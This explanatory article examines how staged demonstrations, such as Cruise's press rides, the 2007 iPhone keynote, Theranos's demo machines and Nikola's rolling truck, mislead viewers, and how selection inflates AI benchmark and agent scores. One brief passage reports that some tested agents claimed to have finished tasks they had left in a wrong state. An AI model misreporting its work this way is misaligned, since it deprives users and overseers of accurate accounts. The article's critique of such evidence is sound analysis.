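# How staged demonstrations for executives and investors distort AI development and evaluation

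## What is a staged demonstration?

A staged demonstration is a showing of a technology in which its maker controls the task, the setting, the number of attempts or the help given. Examples include a chief executive using an unreleased phone on stage and a self-driving car company taking reporters along a route its engineers picked. Makers stage nearly every early showing of a product, since unfinished products fail often and important visitors have little time. The practice is not necessarily dishonest. It matters because people make expensive decisions after watching, and a product that needs another decade of work can perform as smoothly for fifteen minutes as one that is six months from sale.

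The audiences for staged demonstrations have different decisions to make. Chief executives and boards choose whether to keep paying for a project, buy the company behind it or commit to a launch date. Investors settle on a price. In November 2017, the self-driving start-up Zoox was seeking up to $500 million at a valuation of at least $3 billion, roughly double the year before, and was driving potential investors along a San Francisco route it had repeated several times, according to *GM and Zoox Robot Cars Battle It Out in San Francisco*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business. Journalists decide what to tell the public, and customers decide whether to order now or wait. Companies also give demonstrations to business partners. Days before Apple unveiled the iPhone in 2007, Steve Jobs flew to Las Vegas to give a limited demonstration to executives of AT&T, which could have left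 its deal with Apple if the launch had slipped.

### Kinds of demonstration

The technology writer John Gruber proposed a scale for judging announced features in *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* (2025), an essay written after Apple delayed new abilities for its assistant Siri. At level 0, a company announces a feature but will not demonstrate it. At level 1, its staff demonstrate the feature to the press. At level 2, outsiders can try it briefly under supervision. At level 3, people can run it as test software on their own devices, unsupervised. At level 4, it is part of a product on sale.

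Gruber's scale measures how finished a product is. The table below has finer steps at the low end and orders the kinds of demonstration by how much a viewer can learn from them. It also adds independent evaluation, because a company can sell a product for years before anyone outside the company measures how often it works.

| Kind | What happens | The most a viewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Concept film | Actors, animation or edited footage portray a product as its maker imagines it | The maker would like to build this |
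| Hidden human operation | An unseen person does work that the audience believes the machine does, for example by teleoperation (control of a robot or vehicle from a distance) | The machine can carry out the task when a person directs it |
| Scripted run | The maker's staff go through fixed steps with prepared inputs, sometimes with stored results | Some version of the product exists |
| Best of many takes | The maker records several attempts, or takes, and shows the best | The system has succeeded at least once |
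| Rehearsed live run | Staff perform a practised task in front of the audience, where it can fail | The system succeeded this time, on this task |
| Supervised trial | Outsiders use the product briefly while the maker's staff guide them | The system copes with some people who did not build it |
| Unsupervised trial | Outsiders use it for their own purposes | How it behaves for those users |
| Independent evaluation | People outside the maker's control set the tasks, do the scoring and publish the results | How reliable it is on the tasks they tested |

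Reliability here means the share of a system's attempts that succeed under ordinary conditions. A single successful run is weak evidence of reliability, even if the run is genuine.

The order is approximate, and the kinds can overlap: a demonstration can be both scripted and live, or live with a hidden operator. These may look identical to the audience, though a viewer who can ask for a repeat has some chance of telling them apart. At a press briefing in June 2024, Gruber watched an Apple employee use a writing tool to make an email "more friendly", and asked whether every group of journalists saw the same result. The employee said no, undid the change and ran the tool again, and a few of the words came out differently. Stored text would have been the same both times, so Gruber concluded that he was watching working software. He saw no such demonstration of the delayed Siri features, which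 Apple had shown only in what he calls a concept video.

A supervised trial differs from an unsupervised one mainly in who chooses the next step. When Apple let reporters try its Vision Pro headset before release in 2023, each reporter got thirty minutes and what Gruber described as a "guided tour". The roboticist Rodney Brooks tested the driverless-taxi company Cruise by signing up for its app and, like any customer, summoning cars to take him where he chose. He concluded that Cruise had a minimal viable product but that mass adoption was still some way off. A rehearsed ride could hardly have given him grounds for both conclusions.

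### Four questions

Four questions help in judging any showing, whichever row of the table it belongs to:

- Who chose the task? A maker can pick the route, the prompt or the object that its system handles best.
- How many takes were there? A system that usually fails will still produce a good recording if its maker keeps filming.
- What help did the system get? Help includes an intervention, meaning a human who steps in to correct or take over, and also changes to the surroundings that make the task easier.
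- What did the maker tell the audience about all this?

Critics of demonstrations often confuse staging, selection and deception. Staging means arranging the task, the setting and any help the system receives. Selection means showing some results and leaving out others, whether or not each result shown is real. A company can select without staging, for instance by publishing the ten smoothest drives out of a thousand ordinary ones. Deception occurs when the maker leads the audience to believe something false about the task, the takes or the help, and that belief changes what they conclude about the technology.

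An outright lie is easy to classify, but a failure to disclose something is harder because it misleads only if the audience assumes something untrue. Most people expect a promotional film to have cuts, for example, but few would expect a company to have altered the street before a test drive. Whether a deception is also fraud is a separate legal question with its own tests.

The question about disclosure is usually the hardest to answer at the time, since the people who know are the ones giving the show.

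### Cruise's press rides, November 2017

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016. On 28 November 2017, in San Francisco, it gave journalists their first rides in Cruise's self-driving Chevrolet Bolts. The timing appears to have been deliberate. Jalopnik's *GM's Self-Driving Bolt Gets Publicly Stumped By Taco Truck* pointed out that GM was about to present its plans for autonomous cars to Wall Street investors that same week. A Barclays analyst told clients that GM was trying to "fundamentally alter investor perception" of its position.

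The cars did drive themselves. In Insurance Journal's *GM Autonomous Car's Jaunt Through San Francisco Streets Halted by Taco Truck* (2017), a Reuters reporter describes a ride of 2.2 miles that took about fifteen minutes and never exceeded 20 miles an hour. The car counted 117 people, 4 bicycles and 129 other cars along the way. It stopped several times beside traffic cones or behind double-parked vehicles, and each time got past them without help. Then it stopped behind a taco truck where construction workers were ordering lunch. After more than a minute, the backup driver switched the system off and took the wheel.

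Other reporters had different rides, and any one of their reports alone would have given a poor idea of the car. The Wall Street Journal's reporter took one of four available routes, a drive of about twenty minutes through a hilly industrial district. The safety driver never intervened, although some motorists honked and overtook aggressively. Jalopnik noted that the New York Times had no notable trouble and that Wired's correspondent found the ride "herky-jerky".

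A GM spokesperson told Jalopnik that the system had worked as intended at the taco truck. That defence is fair for a test car, which should stop when it has no clear path and let its driver take over, but it is weaker for the driverless business GM was describing to investors.

The following year, Amir Efrati of The Information reported in *Inside Cruise's Bumpy Ride* (2018) that Cruise had trimmed at least one bush in the Dogpatch neighbourhood before showing the cars to some journalists, so that the cars would not mistake it for a moving object and swerve. His source for this was one unnamed person "briefed about the matter". Efrati added that another start-up, Voyage, had done the same for its robotaxis near San Jose. Neither the Reuters nor the Journal account of the rides mentions any trimming.

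Bushes were a known weakness for Cruise cars, which Efrati found sometimes slowed or stopped for one at the side of the road. If the report is right, Cruise removed something the car was bad at from the route by cutting back the bush, so a smooth ride past that spot was no evidence of how the car would do on the next street. The trimming made little difference to most of what the reporters saw, since the cars still had to deal with the pedestrians, trams and delivery trucks.

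The choice of route probably hid more than the pruning did. According to Efrati, Cruise had "blacklisted" some intersections and streets, including some with faint traffic lights, roundabouts or merging lanes, and its cars detoured around them. Some employees had stopped using the company's ride service because a trip could take ten or twenty minutes longer than with a human driver. The cars also had trouble with construction zones and with two-way residential streets too narrow for two cars to pass. A passenger on a two-mile route that Cruise chose was unlikely to discover most of this.

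By the four questions, this was staging with very little selection. Cruise chose the routes, but each reporter got one live take, and the company could not discard a bad one. A safety driver was in plain view. Cruise had even published videos of its cars getting stuck, and Jalopnik gave it credit for that. The case for deception is narrow and rests on the bush.

The rides could not show that GM would meet its timetable. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had promised self-driving cars within "quarters, not years", and GM's president repeated the promise to the reporters. Cruise won approval to carry paying passengers in San Francisco in June 2022, more than four years later, according to Fortune (2023). The same article describes a driverless ride that went smoothly for most of half an hour before it alarmed the reporter. Cruise's service left the city in 2023 after one of its cars dragged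 a pedestrian, according to *As Cruise reboots, Waymo robotaxis are everywhere in Frisco* (Payne, 2024).

### Engelbart, 1968

A heavily staged demonstration can still give a completely accurate picture of the technology. On 9 December 1968 the engineer Douglas Engelbart sat at a console in front of a computer conference in San Francisco and spent ninety minutes using NLS ("online system"), which his laboratory had built. The audience, which the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Doug's Great Demo* estimates at about 2,000 people, saw the mouse in public for the first time, along with linked documents, shared screens and live video of colleagues in another city.

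The computer was about thirty miles from the hall, in Menlo Park, so Engelbart's team leased two microwave links, put antennas on roofs and on a truck, and built electronics to send his keystrokes over a telephone line. About seventeen people took part, including the lead engineer, Bill English, who mixed the video from the back of the hall. The demonstration put research money at risk. In *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop* (1986), Engelbart recalled that the government officials who funded him effectively had to say "Don't tell me!", because a flop would have meant trouble for everyone.

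All of that effort went into letting people see the system rather than making it look more capable. Engelbart wrote that the team used no specially made features, only NLS as it worked at the time. In the transcript, *1968 Demo*, he told the audience within the first minute or so that a sizeable staff was backing him up between the hall and Menlo Park. He said that his group did its daily work on the system and had about six consoles running. He also mistyped, lost his place and joked that he had not warmed up yet, which is some evidence that the demonstration was live.

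The mouse, windows and on-screen editing reached ordinary users, largely through former members of his laboratory who went to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. NLS itself did not. According to the Computer History Museum, grants dried up after 1969 and many network users beyond the laboratory found the system hard to learn. The demonstration was good evidence that NLS worked, but its presenters had built the system and practised with it daily for months, so it was poor evidence that other people would take to it.

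### The iPhone, 2007

Apple's first iPhone is the more awkward case, because the product that Jobs showed on 9 January 2007 barely worked. The journalist Fred Vogelstein described it in *Dogfight* (2013), excerpted by Macmillan as *The Moon Mission*, drawing largely on the memories of Andy Grignon, the engineer in charge of the phone's radios. About a hundred phones existed. They could play part of a song or video but crashed before the end. A user could send an email and then browse the web, but doing these in the reverse order caused problems. After five days of rehearsal the phones were still dropping calls, freezing and shutting down.

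The engineers had found by trial and error what they called the golden path, a fixed order of steps that an unfinished product can get through without crashing. Jobs kept to it on stage. He had several phones within reach so he could switch when one ran out of memory. Engineers had soldered antenna wires to the phones to shorten the distance the Wi-Fi signal had to travel, and had set the wireless equipment to frequencies not permitted in the United States so nobody in the audience could interfere. AT&T brought in a portable cell tower. The radio was likely to crash at some point in ninety minutes, so the team programmed the display to show five bars whatever the real signal strength.

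Most of this was staging, and the calls and web pages were real. But the five bars gave the audience a false reading of the component that Grignon's team expected to fail, so that people would not notice if it did. By the definition above, that was a small deception, and it became public only years later.

The phone went on sale that June, and Apple had sold more than a billion by 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *The iPhone is 10 years old* (2017). But nobody in the hall could have told from the golden path alone whether the iPhone would be ready in six months or never. Gruber recalls that Apple let a handful of journalists handle prototypes at the event, and that most of the phone worked, though some of the apps were just screenshots. Those few minutes with the prototypes gave better evidence of the phone's readiness than the keynote did.

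Apple's situation differed from Cruise's largely in the work that remained. Apple's engineers had to fix a list of faults in memory and radio software and set up a production line, all for a device they controlled completely. Cruise's engineers faced what Efrati described as a seemingly limitless supply of rare situations on streets they did not control. He quoted a Waymo engineering director as saying, "When you’re 90% done you still have 90% to go."

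## How much does a successful demonstration prove?

A successful demonstration is stronger evidence of reliability if the maker needed few attempts to produce it and a much worse system would rarely have done as well.

### The best of ten takes

Suppose a robot folds a shirt correctly in 30% of its attempts, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so if its maker films ten attempts, there is about a 97% chance that at least one is good enough to publish. A far better robot, which succeeds 90% of the time, has only about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of succeeding ten times in a row, so it will probably fail at least once if it has to fold ten shirts in front of an audience.

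Suppose a video shows a robot succeeding at a task, and the viewer doesn't know whether it is a good robot that succeeds 90% of the time or a poor one that succeeds 30% of the time. The viewer should compare how likely each robot was to produce the video. If the maker filmed a single take and committed to showing it whatever the result, a success favours the good robot by 3 to 1. If the video is the best of ten takes, a success favours the good robot by only 1.03 to 1, because both robots would nearly always succeed at least once. For a viewer who began undecided, the single take raises the probability that this is the good robot from 50% to 75%, while the best of ten raises it to just under 51%.

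| What the viewer learns | Chance with the 90% robot | Chance with the 30% robot | Odds in favour of the 90% robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only take succeeded | 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 |
| The best of ten takes succeeded | Almost 100% | 97% | 1.03 to 1 |
| Seven of ten takes succeeded | 5.7% | 0.9% | 6.4 to 1 |
| All ten takes succeeded | 35% | 0.0006% | 59,000 to 1 |

A maker that admits to three failures in ten therefore gives better evidence than one that shows a single perfect take. Viewers often don't know how many takes there were. If a viewer thinks the video is equally likely to be the only take or the best of ten, it favours the good robot by about 1.5 to 1, which is weak grounds for investing.

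Failures can be more informative than successes. According to The Information, Cruise told California regulators that its safety drivers had taken over less than once per 1,000 miles in the year to November 2017. At that rate, a takeover should happen on about one in 450 rides of 2.2 miles, the length of the press ride that ended behind a taco truck. That ride made headlines because it went wrong, so it can't be treated as a random one, but even twenty rides of that length would have only about a 4% chance of including a takeover at the reported rate. Takeovers in central San Francisco were probably much more common than the official figure. Companies had considerable leeway in what they reported, and a takeover by a driver who gave up waiting behind a taco truck may not have counted.

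### Pass@k and pass^k

Researchers who test AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software) use two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share it completes in all k. *Claw-Eval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, describes them as upper and lower bounds on performance. The gap between them widens quickly as k grows. In an example from *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 34% chance of three successes.

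The largest recent comparison is *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). They gave 18 models the same 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking, and ran each task 20 times. After every attempt, a program checked the simulated company's records, and the agent got credit only if it had made the right changes and no others. The table shows five of the models.

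| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks passed at least once in 20 | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

The last column counts only tasks passed in all 20 attempts. Li and colleagues report somewhat higher pass^20 figures for most models because they estimate them from each task's success rate, which gives some credit for a task passed 19 times out of 20.

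GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have average scores within a point of each other, but Kimi-K3 would look better in a demonstration. With 20 takes per task, its maker could film a success on 476 of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra's maker could do so on only 360. A business that needs to get the same kind of refund right every day would still be better off with GPT-6 Astra, which passed 231 tasks every time, compared with 68 for Kimi-K3.

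The results also show where the shirt-folding arithmetic fails. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have passed a task 20 times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. It did so on 241 tasks and never succeeded on another 106, so its failures cluster on particular tasks. A presenter who has the list of 241 can run one of them live with some confidence, without needing retakes. Choosing the task can therefore mislead an audience as much as choosing the take, even when the demonstration is live. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage data analysis, found the same unevenness over three attempts. GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal on one type of task, while on another type 11 of 13 agents got no task right all three times.

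*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* calls pass^k the true measure of whether an agent is ready to work without human supervision. That is right for refunds, where a mistake costs money and nobody is checking, but too strict for work whose results someone can easily check. A programmer whose tests reliably catch bad code can run an agent ten times and keep a version that passes, so pass@10 is the more relevant number. One success is also enough if the product is a mathematical proof that a computer can verify.

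An audience cannot always do such checking, though. Across 14 models, Li and colleagues classified an average of 10% of failures as wrong updates, in which the agent changed the records but left them in the wrong state. Some of these agents reported that they had finished the job, which would look like a success in a demonstration.

### Google's ten routes

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, began with a test in which people outside the team chose the tasks, but the engineers could attempt them as many times as they liked. According to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020), Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the team in early 2009 to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. The team completed its first route by that December and the last about nine months later.

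In *Are you a good driver?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Search Engine, Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, describes how Page and Brin chose the routes. They searched Google Maps for tricky roads and picked routes that included Market Street and Lombard Street in San Francisco, the Bay Bridge, Lake Tahoe and Highway 1 towards Los Angeles. The engineers therefore could not avoid the car's weak points, whereas Cruise later did so by blacklisting intersections. But Thrun's engineers could repeat a route as often as they liked until they had one clean run. A member of the team described the exercise as a proof of concept: "Can you even make this happen once?" One night the team regrouped at the office, went back out at about 11 p.m. and finished the route by 1 a.m.

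A car that needed help quite often could still have completed ten clean routes. Suppose it needed an intervention every 50 miles on average, at random points. A 100-mile route would then bring two interventions on average, and the chance of having none would be e^−2, or about 13.5%, so the team would need about seven tries per route. If it abandoned each try at the first intervention, all ten routes would take only about 3,200 miles of driving. Even a car that needed help every 20 miles could have finished them in about 30,000 miles. The cars drove more than 140,000 miles with occasional help, according to CBS News, which was relaying the 2010 New York Times report that made the project public.

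This probably gives the engineers too little credit. After each failure they knew what the car couldn't handle and went back to fix it, rather than just trying again. The car that completed the tenth route was presumably much better than the one that started the first, although some of the improvement may have been specific to those roads.

CBS News reported that seven cars had driven 1,000 miles without needing human intervention. In his blog post *Google robocar breakthrough*, Brad Templeton took this to mean "stretches of up to 1,000 miles". If the figure referred to the ten routes, as seems likely, the cars need not have driven more than 100 miles at a stretch without intervention. The difference matters because a car that needs help every 50 miles on average would drive 1,000 miles without it only about once in 500 million tries. To have an even chance, it would have to average about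 1,400 miles between interventions.

Google had more control over the task in a later official test than in its founders' private challenge, and the test was easier to pass, at least compared with any single run of the challenge. When Nevada's motor vehicle department examined the car in May 2012, Google chose the route and set limits on the road and weather conditions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*. The car passed even though Google's engineers had to take control twice during the drive.

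### How many clean runs are enough?

According to the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, a system with no failures in n trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A system that fails with probability p has probability (1 − p)^n of completing n trials without a failure, which is close to e^−pn for small p. That probability falls to 5% when pn reaches about 3, and a higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely.

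After ten runs without a failure, a system's true failure rate could still be about 26%. To support a claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, its maker needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, far more than any executive would watch.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. In early 2009 Google's engineers practised in the car park of a concert venue and on an empty runway, then took a car onto a public road with a 45 mph limit. One of them told Search Engine that it wove "like a drunken sailor". The car had drifted a foot or two from side to side on the runway too, but the runway was so wide that nobody had noticed. Another thousand runs there would have added to the clean record without exposing the fault.

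Engineers often measure reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three. By the rule of three, each extra nine takes ten times as many trials without a failure to confirm, from 30 to 300 to 3,000. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work from 2017 to 2022, argued that a demonstration which works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that achieving each further nine takes about the same amount of work again. Sacha Arnoud, the Waymo director who spoke of still having 90% to go, thought the effort rose more steeply. He said that finishing the last 10% takes ten times the initial effort, according to The Information, and that it requires ten times the team, ten times the sensor capability and similar improvements in testing. The harder tasks that Waymo (2016) described working on at this stage included responding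 to crossing guards, emergency vehicles and construction zones. Each of these situations is rare, so engineers must drive a long way to encounter it, and a fix for one may not help with another.

Karpathy and Arnoud give conflicting accounts of how fast the required effort rises, but on either account a smooth demonstration comes early in the work and stops being a useful measure of progress long before the work is done. In 2013 Thrun estimated that Google's car, left to itself, could go about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake, according to a New Yorker article by Burkhard Bilger quoted in *On Google's self-driving car*. Google did not yet consider the car fit for customers. At that rate, it would complete a 100-mile freeway demonstration without a major mistake 99.8% of the time, and no passenger could tell it from a car that was a hundred times safer.

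The best-known calculation of how much driving would be enough is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet was at least as safe, its maker would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. This figure comes from the rule of three again, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

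Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far. It publishes a running comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% lower. Waymo's cars had about 3 of these, while average human drivers would have had about 58, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

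This does not settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. At the death rate they used, average drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's distance. A fleet with one or two deaths might be safer or just lucky, and only zero deaths would come close to meeting their standard. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, which are common enough to compare. That is a sensible way to get an answer in less than a few decades, but the answer is not about deaths alone.

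Waymo's comparison with human drivers also calls for caution because it leaves out freeways, covers cities that get little snow, and includes drunk and distracted drivers in the human average. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also pointed out that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. However, federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and anyone can download the data and check the calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million driverless miles. It found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Their overall crash rate was 68% lower, though it varied from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

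Waymo's record is strong evidence mainly because customers, rather than the company, decided where to go within the service area, and the record includes the bad trips as well as the good ones.

### The best of many scores

Selection also inflates benchmark scores. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of an AI model, so their scores differ only by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. The excess is about 0.6 standard deviations with two versions and about 2.5 with a hundred.

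If a model's true score is 70 and its results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, a company that runs the test ten times and publishes only the best result will report about 73 on average, without falsifying anything. Scores on a public leaderboard can be inflated in the same way when a company tests several variants privately and releases only the one that scores highest.

Choosing the version with the best score does less harm when the versions really differ in quality, because the best score then tends to belong to one of the better versions. The published score will still usually be too high, but the company may well have picked the right model to sell.

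### Can viewers correct for selection?

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that sellers should not be able to fool rational buyers by choosing what to show. They reasoned that buyers will assume the worst about anything a seller withholds, which forces nearly every seller to reveal it.

Suppose products range in quality from 1 to 5, all equally common, and sellers can either prove the quality or stay silent. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to prove it. Buyers would realise that only 1s, 2s and 3s were still silent and lower their estimate to 2, so sellers with a 3 would speak up. The estimate would then fall to 1.5 and sellers with a 2 would speak up, leaving only the 1s with anything to gain from silence. By this reasoning, an investor who watches a video that doesn't mention the number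 of takes should assume there were a great many.

The argument holds only if sellers can easily prove what they reveal and buyers know that there is something to reveal. Demonstrations often meet neither condition. A start-up can say that its video was the first take, but it can't easily prove that no earlier footage exists. An audience may not know that a company has a list of streets its cars avoid, so the company's silence about the list doesn't arouse suspicion.

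People also depart from the theory when its conditions do hold. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested it in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a high guess. Players revealed high numbers and tended to hide low ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. The players who stayed silent had, on average, judged the guessers correctly.

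Guessers became more sceptical when they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. The result is therefore more worrying for investors in new technology than for shoppers, because investors get less feedback and wait longer for it. An investor in driverless cars may wait ten years to learn whether a demonstration ride was representative, and will see few comparable cases in the meantime, whereas a shopper can tell within a week that a new toaster is disappointing.

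Forcing companies to disclose more may not be enough. In a related experiment, reported in *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin required players to report their number truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Players chose complicated reports more than half the time and profited because guessers made systematic mistakes in reading them. Small print about test conditions could mislead viewers in the same way.

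Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021) that selected evidence can sometimes tell a decision-maker more than the same amount of random evidence, for example when the noise follows a bell curve. The highest of ten scores is too high on average, but it varies less than a single random score, with a standard deviation about 40% smaller. A viewer who knows that it is the best of ten can subtract the expected excess, which is 1.5 times the standard deviation of a single score, and get a more accurate estimate than one random score would have given. For some other kinds of noise, selected evidence is always less informative.

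To make this correction, a viewer must know how many attempts there were and how noisy the scores are. Someone who allows for ten attempts when there were a hundred will still overestimate the model by about one standard deviation. No correction works for the shirt-folding video, because when almost any robot can succeed at least once in ten takes, a success no longer distinguishes the good ones. In every case, all ten results are better evidence than the best one alone, and a company that publishes only the best has usually seen the other nine.

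## What did the Theranos, Nikola and Tesla demonstrations hide?

Outsiders seldom learn how a company prepared a demonstration, because the people who know have little reason to tell. Court cases are the main exception, since employees have to testify under oath and their emails become exhibits. Theranos, Nikola and Tesla all faced cases over claims about their technology, and those cases left an unusually full record. The record is selective, because prosecutors and plaintiffs looked for the most damaging evidence, and some of it consists of allegations that the companies never admitted.

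### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003. Government lawyers Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar (2023) wrote in *Brief for the United States as Appellee* that she told investors Theranos had built a single machine that could run any test a conventional laboratory offered, using blood from a finger instead of a vein. According to a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) complaint reported by the Los Angeles Times (2018), Holmes showed potential investors machines about the size of a desktop computer. A phlebotomist pricked the visitors' fingers, and staff then put the blood into a machine or took it away for processing.

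Daniel Edlin, a project manager who reported directly to Holmes, helped set up these visits. He testified at her trial in October 2021 about what the guests did not see.

Some Theranos machines ran a program called the demo app. A software developer had recommended it for demonstrations because it "shields protocol failures from the client". A protocol is the series of steps the machine follows to run a test. According to the blog Prison Professors, a prosecutor asked Edlin whether a machine would still appear to be working if an error had stopped it from returning a result, and he answered, "Right." *Theranos' Test Demo Hid Failures From Investors, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2021) reports that Theranos programmed its devices to hide failures on at least one occasion. It is unclear how many visitors saw a machine set up this way.

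Theranos also had a "null protocol", which ran a machine without testing any blood. When guests did give blood, staff sometimes put it into the small containers designed for Theranos's Edison machine, then carried it to the company's laboratory, The Almanac reported. One trial exhibit was an email telling laboratory staff to "hand-off" finger-prick samples for processing in the laboratory. Another email, sent in 2013 and copied to Holmes, showed that managers had told Edlin to change or remove certain test results during demonstrations, according to CBS News' *Theranos Trial*.

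The SEC alleged that Theranos often tested investors' blood on other manufacturers' analysers because its own could not run all the tests it offered them. Investors who sued the company claimed that it had secretly bought such equipment through a subsidiary, Protegic Procurement, and modified it to work with small samples. Morris (2017) reports in *Plaintiff* that Theranos said such purchases were common among companies developing new technology and that it had not meant to deceive anyone.

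According to courtroom updates in KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, Edlin said that Theranos machines ran in a "demo mode" while other companies' machines tested the guests' blood, and that staff then deleted or changed anomalous results. Together, these practices meant that a guest could give blood, watch a Theranos machine run and receive a believable report, even though that machine had not tested the blood.

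Under cross-examination the next day, Edlin gave more innocent explanations. He said that the null protocol was for guests who were not having blood drawn and only wanted to see the machines or their on-screen graphics, and that the demo app was also meant to meet different visitors' requests. Samples were sent to the laboratory, he said, because Theranos planned to do the same for its first customers at the pharmacy chain Walgreens, collecting their blood in the shop and shipping it away for testing. Holmes's lawyer argued that this was no secret, and produced a Wall Street Journal article by a reporter who had gone through the same procedure and praised the technology. Edlin answered "Of course not" when the lawyer asked whether anyone had been trying to deceive visitors.

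The explanation of the null protocol is reasonable if accurate, since few people would judge a blood test by watching a machine with no blood in it. The Walgreens explanation is weaker. Guests could see the sample leave the room, but even those who knew about the laboratory could assume it was full of Theranos machines. The demo app is even harder to excuse, because there is no obvious reason to hide an error from someone who only wants to look at the screen.

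Changing or removing results may sometimes have had a decent motive, because a laboratory that doubts a result should not give it to a patient. But one of the main things an investor needs to know is how often the machine produces doubtful results, and they can't tell if those results have been removed.

Apple also hid a fault when it set the iPhone's signal display to always show five bars, but it had months to repair the radio before anyone bought the phone. Theranos began offering tests to Walgreens customers in September 2013, the same year as the email about changing results. Colthurst and colleagues say that its device could never complete more than 12 types of blood test, and that the company ran most of those customers' tests on other manufacturers' machines without disclosing it.

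The exhibits link Holmes more clearly to the demonstrations in general than to each of these practices. The exhibit list from her sworn SEC testimony includes an email she wrote on 13 August 2013, copied to the company's president, Sunny Balwani, with the subject line "Re devices in the demo room for tomorrow's meeting". The subject line doesn't show whether she knew about the demo app. Edlin said he had relied on Theranos's lead scientist for information about the technology, and he agreed with the defence that he had never put forward anything he believed to be false. Theranos's business partners apparently knew much less. The Portland Press Herald reported an allegation that Holmes had led pharmacy executives through a room full of Theranos analysers that could not be used for clinical testing.

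The Edison worked for some tests. The defence showed the jury emails from Melissa Givens, a doctor with the US military's Africa Command, who wrote that a device tested in Cameroon, Uganda and South Sudan "seemed to function well in the environment". But the Edison could run only about 12 tests, while Theranos's published menu listed more than 200. If a visitor had picked three tests at random from a menu of 200 and insisted on watching the machine produce the results, the chance that it could run all three would have been about 1 in 6,000.

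Few guests would have thought of that, or felt able to ask. But they could have had their blood tested at an ordinary laboratory on the same day and compared the results, or telephoned Pfizer. In 2010 Holmes had sent Walgreens favourable reports on the device with drug companies' logos on them, and had described the reports as independent. According to Colthurst and colleagues, neither Pfizer nor Schering-Plough had validated the device or agreed to the use of its logo, and Pfizer had found a Theranos report "not believable". The media owner Rupert Murdoch gave blood in a demonstration and emailed Holmes in 2015 to ask about it, but he never got his results.

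### Nikola

In January 2018 Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, posted a YouTube video titled "Nikola One Electric Semi Truck in motion", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Electric Truck Company To Pay $125 Million Settlement for Misleading Investors*. The video showed a large truck that seemed to cruise along a highway. The truck had "hydrogen electric" written on its side, but Courthouse News describes it as a natural-gas vehicle.

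According to Milton's indictment, as quoted by Mondaq, a large multinational corporation asked in 2017 to use the Nikola One in a commercial celebrating innovation. The plan included a shot of the truck coming to a stop at a stop sign. The truck could not drive, so a crew towed it to the top of a hill, where the "driver" released the brakes and let it roll down.

Even a gentle hill can produce convincing footage of a moving truck. Suppose a road falls 3 metres in every 100, a slope that a camera can easily hide, and friction in the tyres and bearings cancels a third of gravity's pull along the road. Ignoring air resistance, a truck starting from rest would reach about 45 miles an hour within a kilometre, so its speed on film would not be evidence that it had an engine.

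People are used to tricks in commercials and might not have cared how the truck moved in this one, but they naturally take a truck maker's own video as evidence about the product. The title was literally true, since a truck rolling downhill is in motion. But a truck maker would only announce that its prototype is moving to show that it works, so Nikola's wording led viewers to infer, falsely, that the prototype worked.

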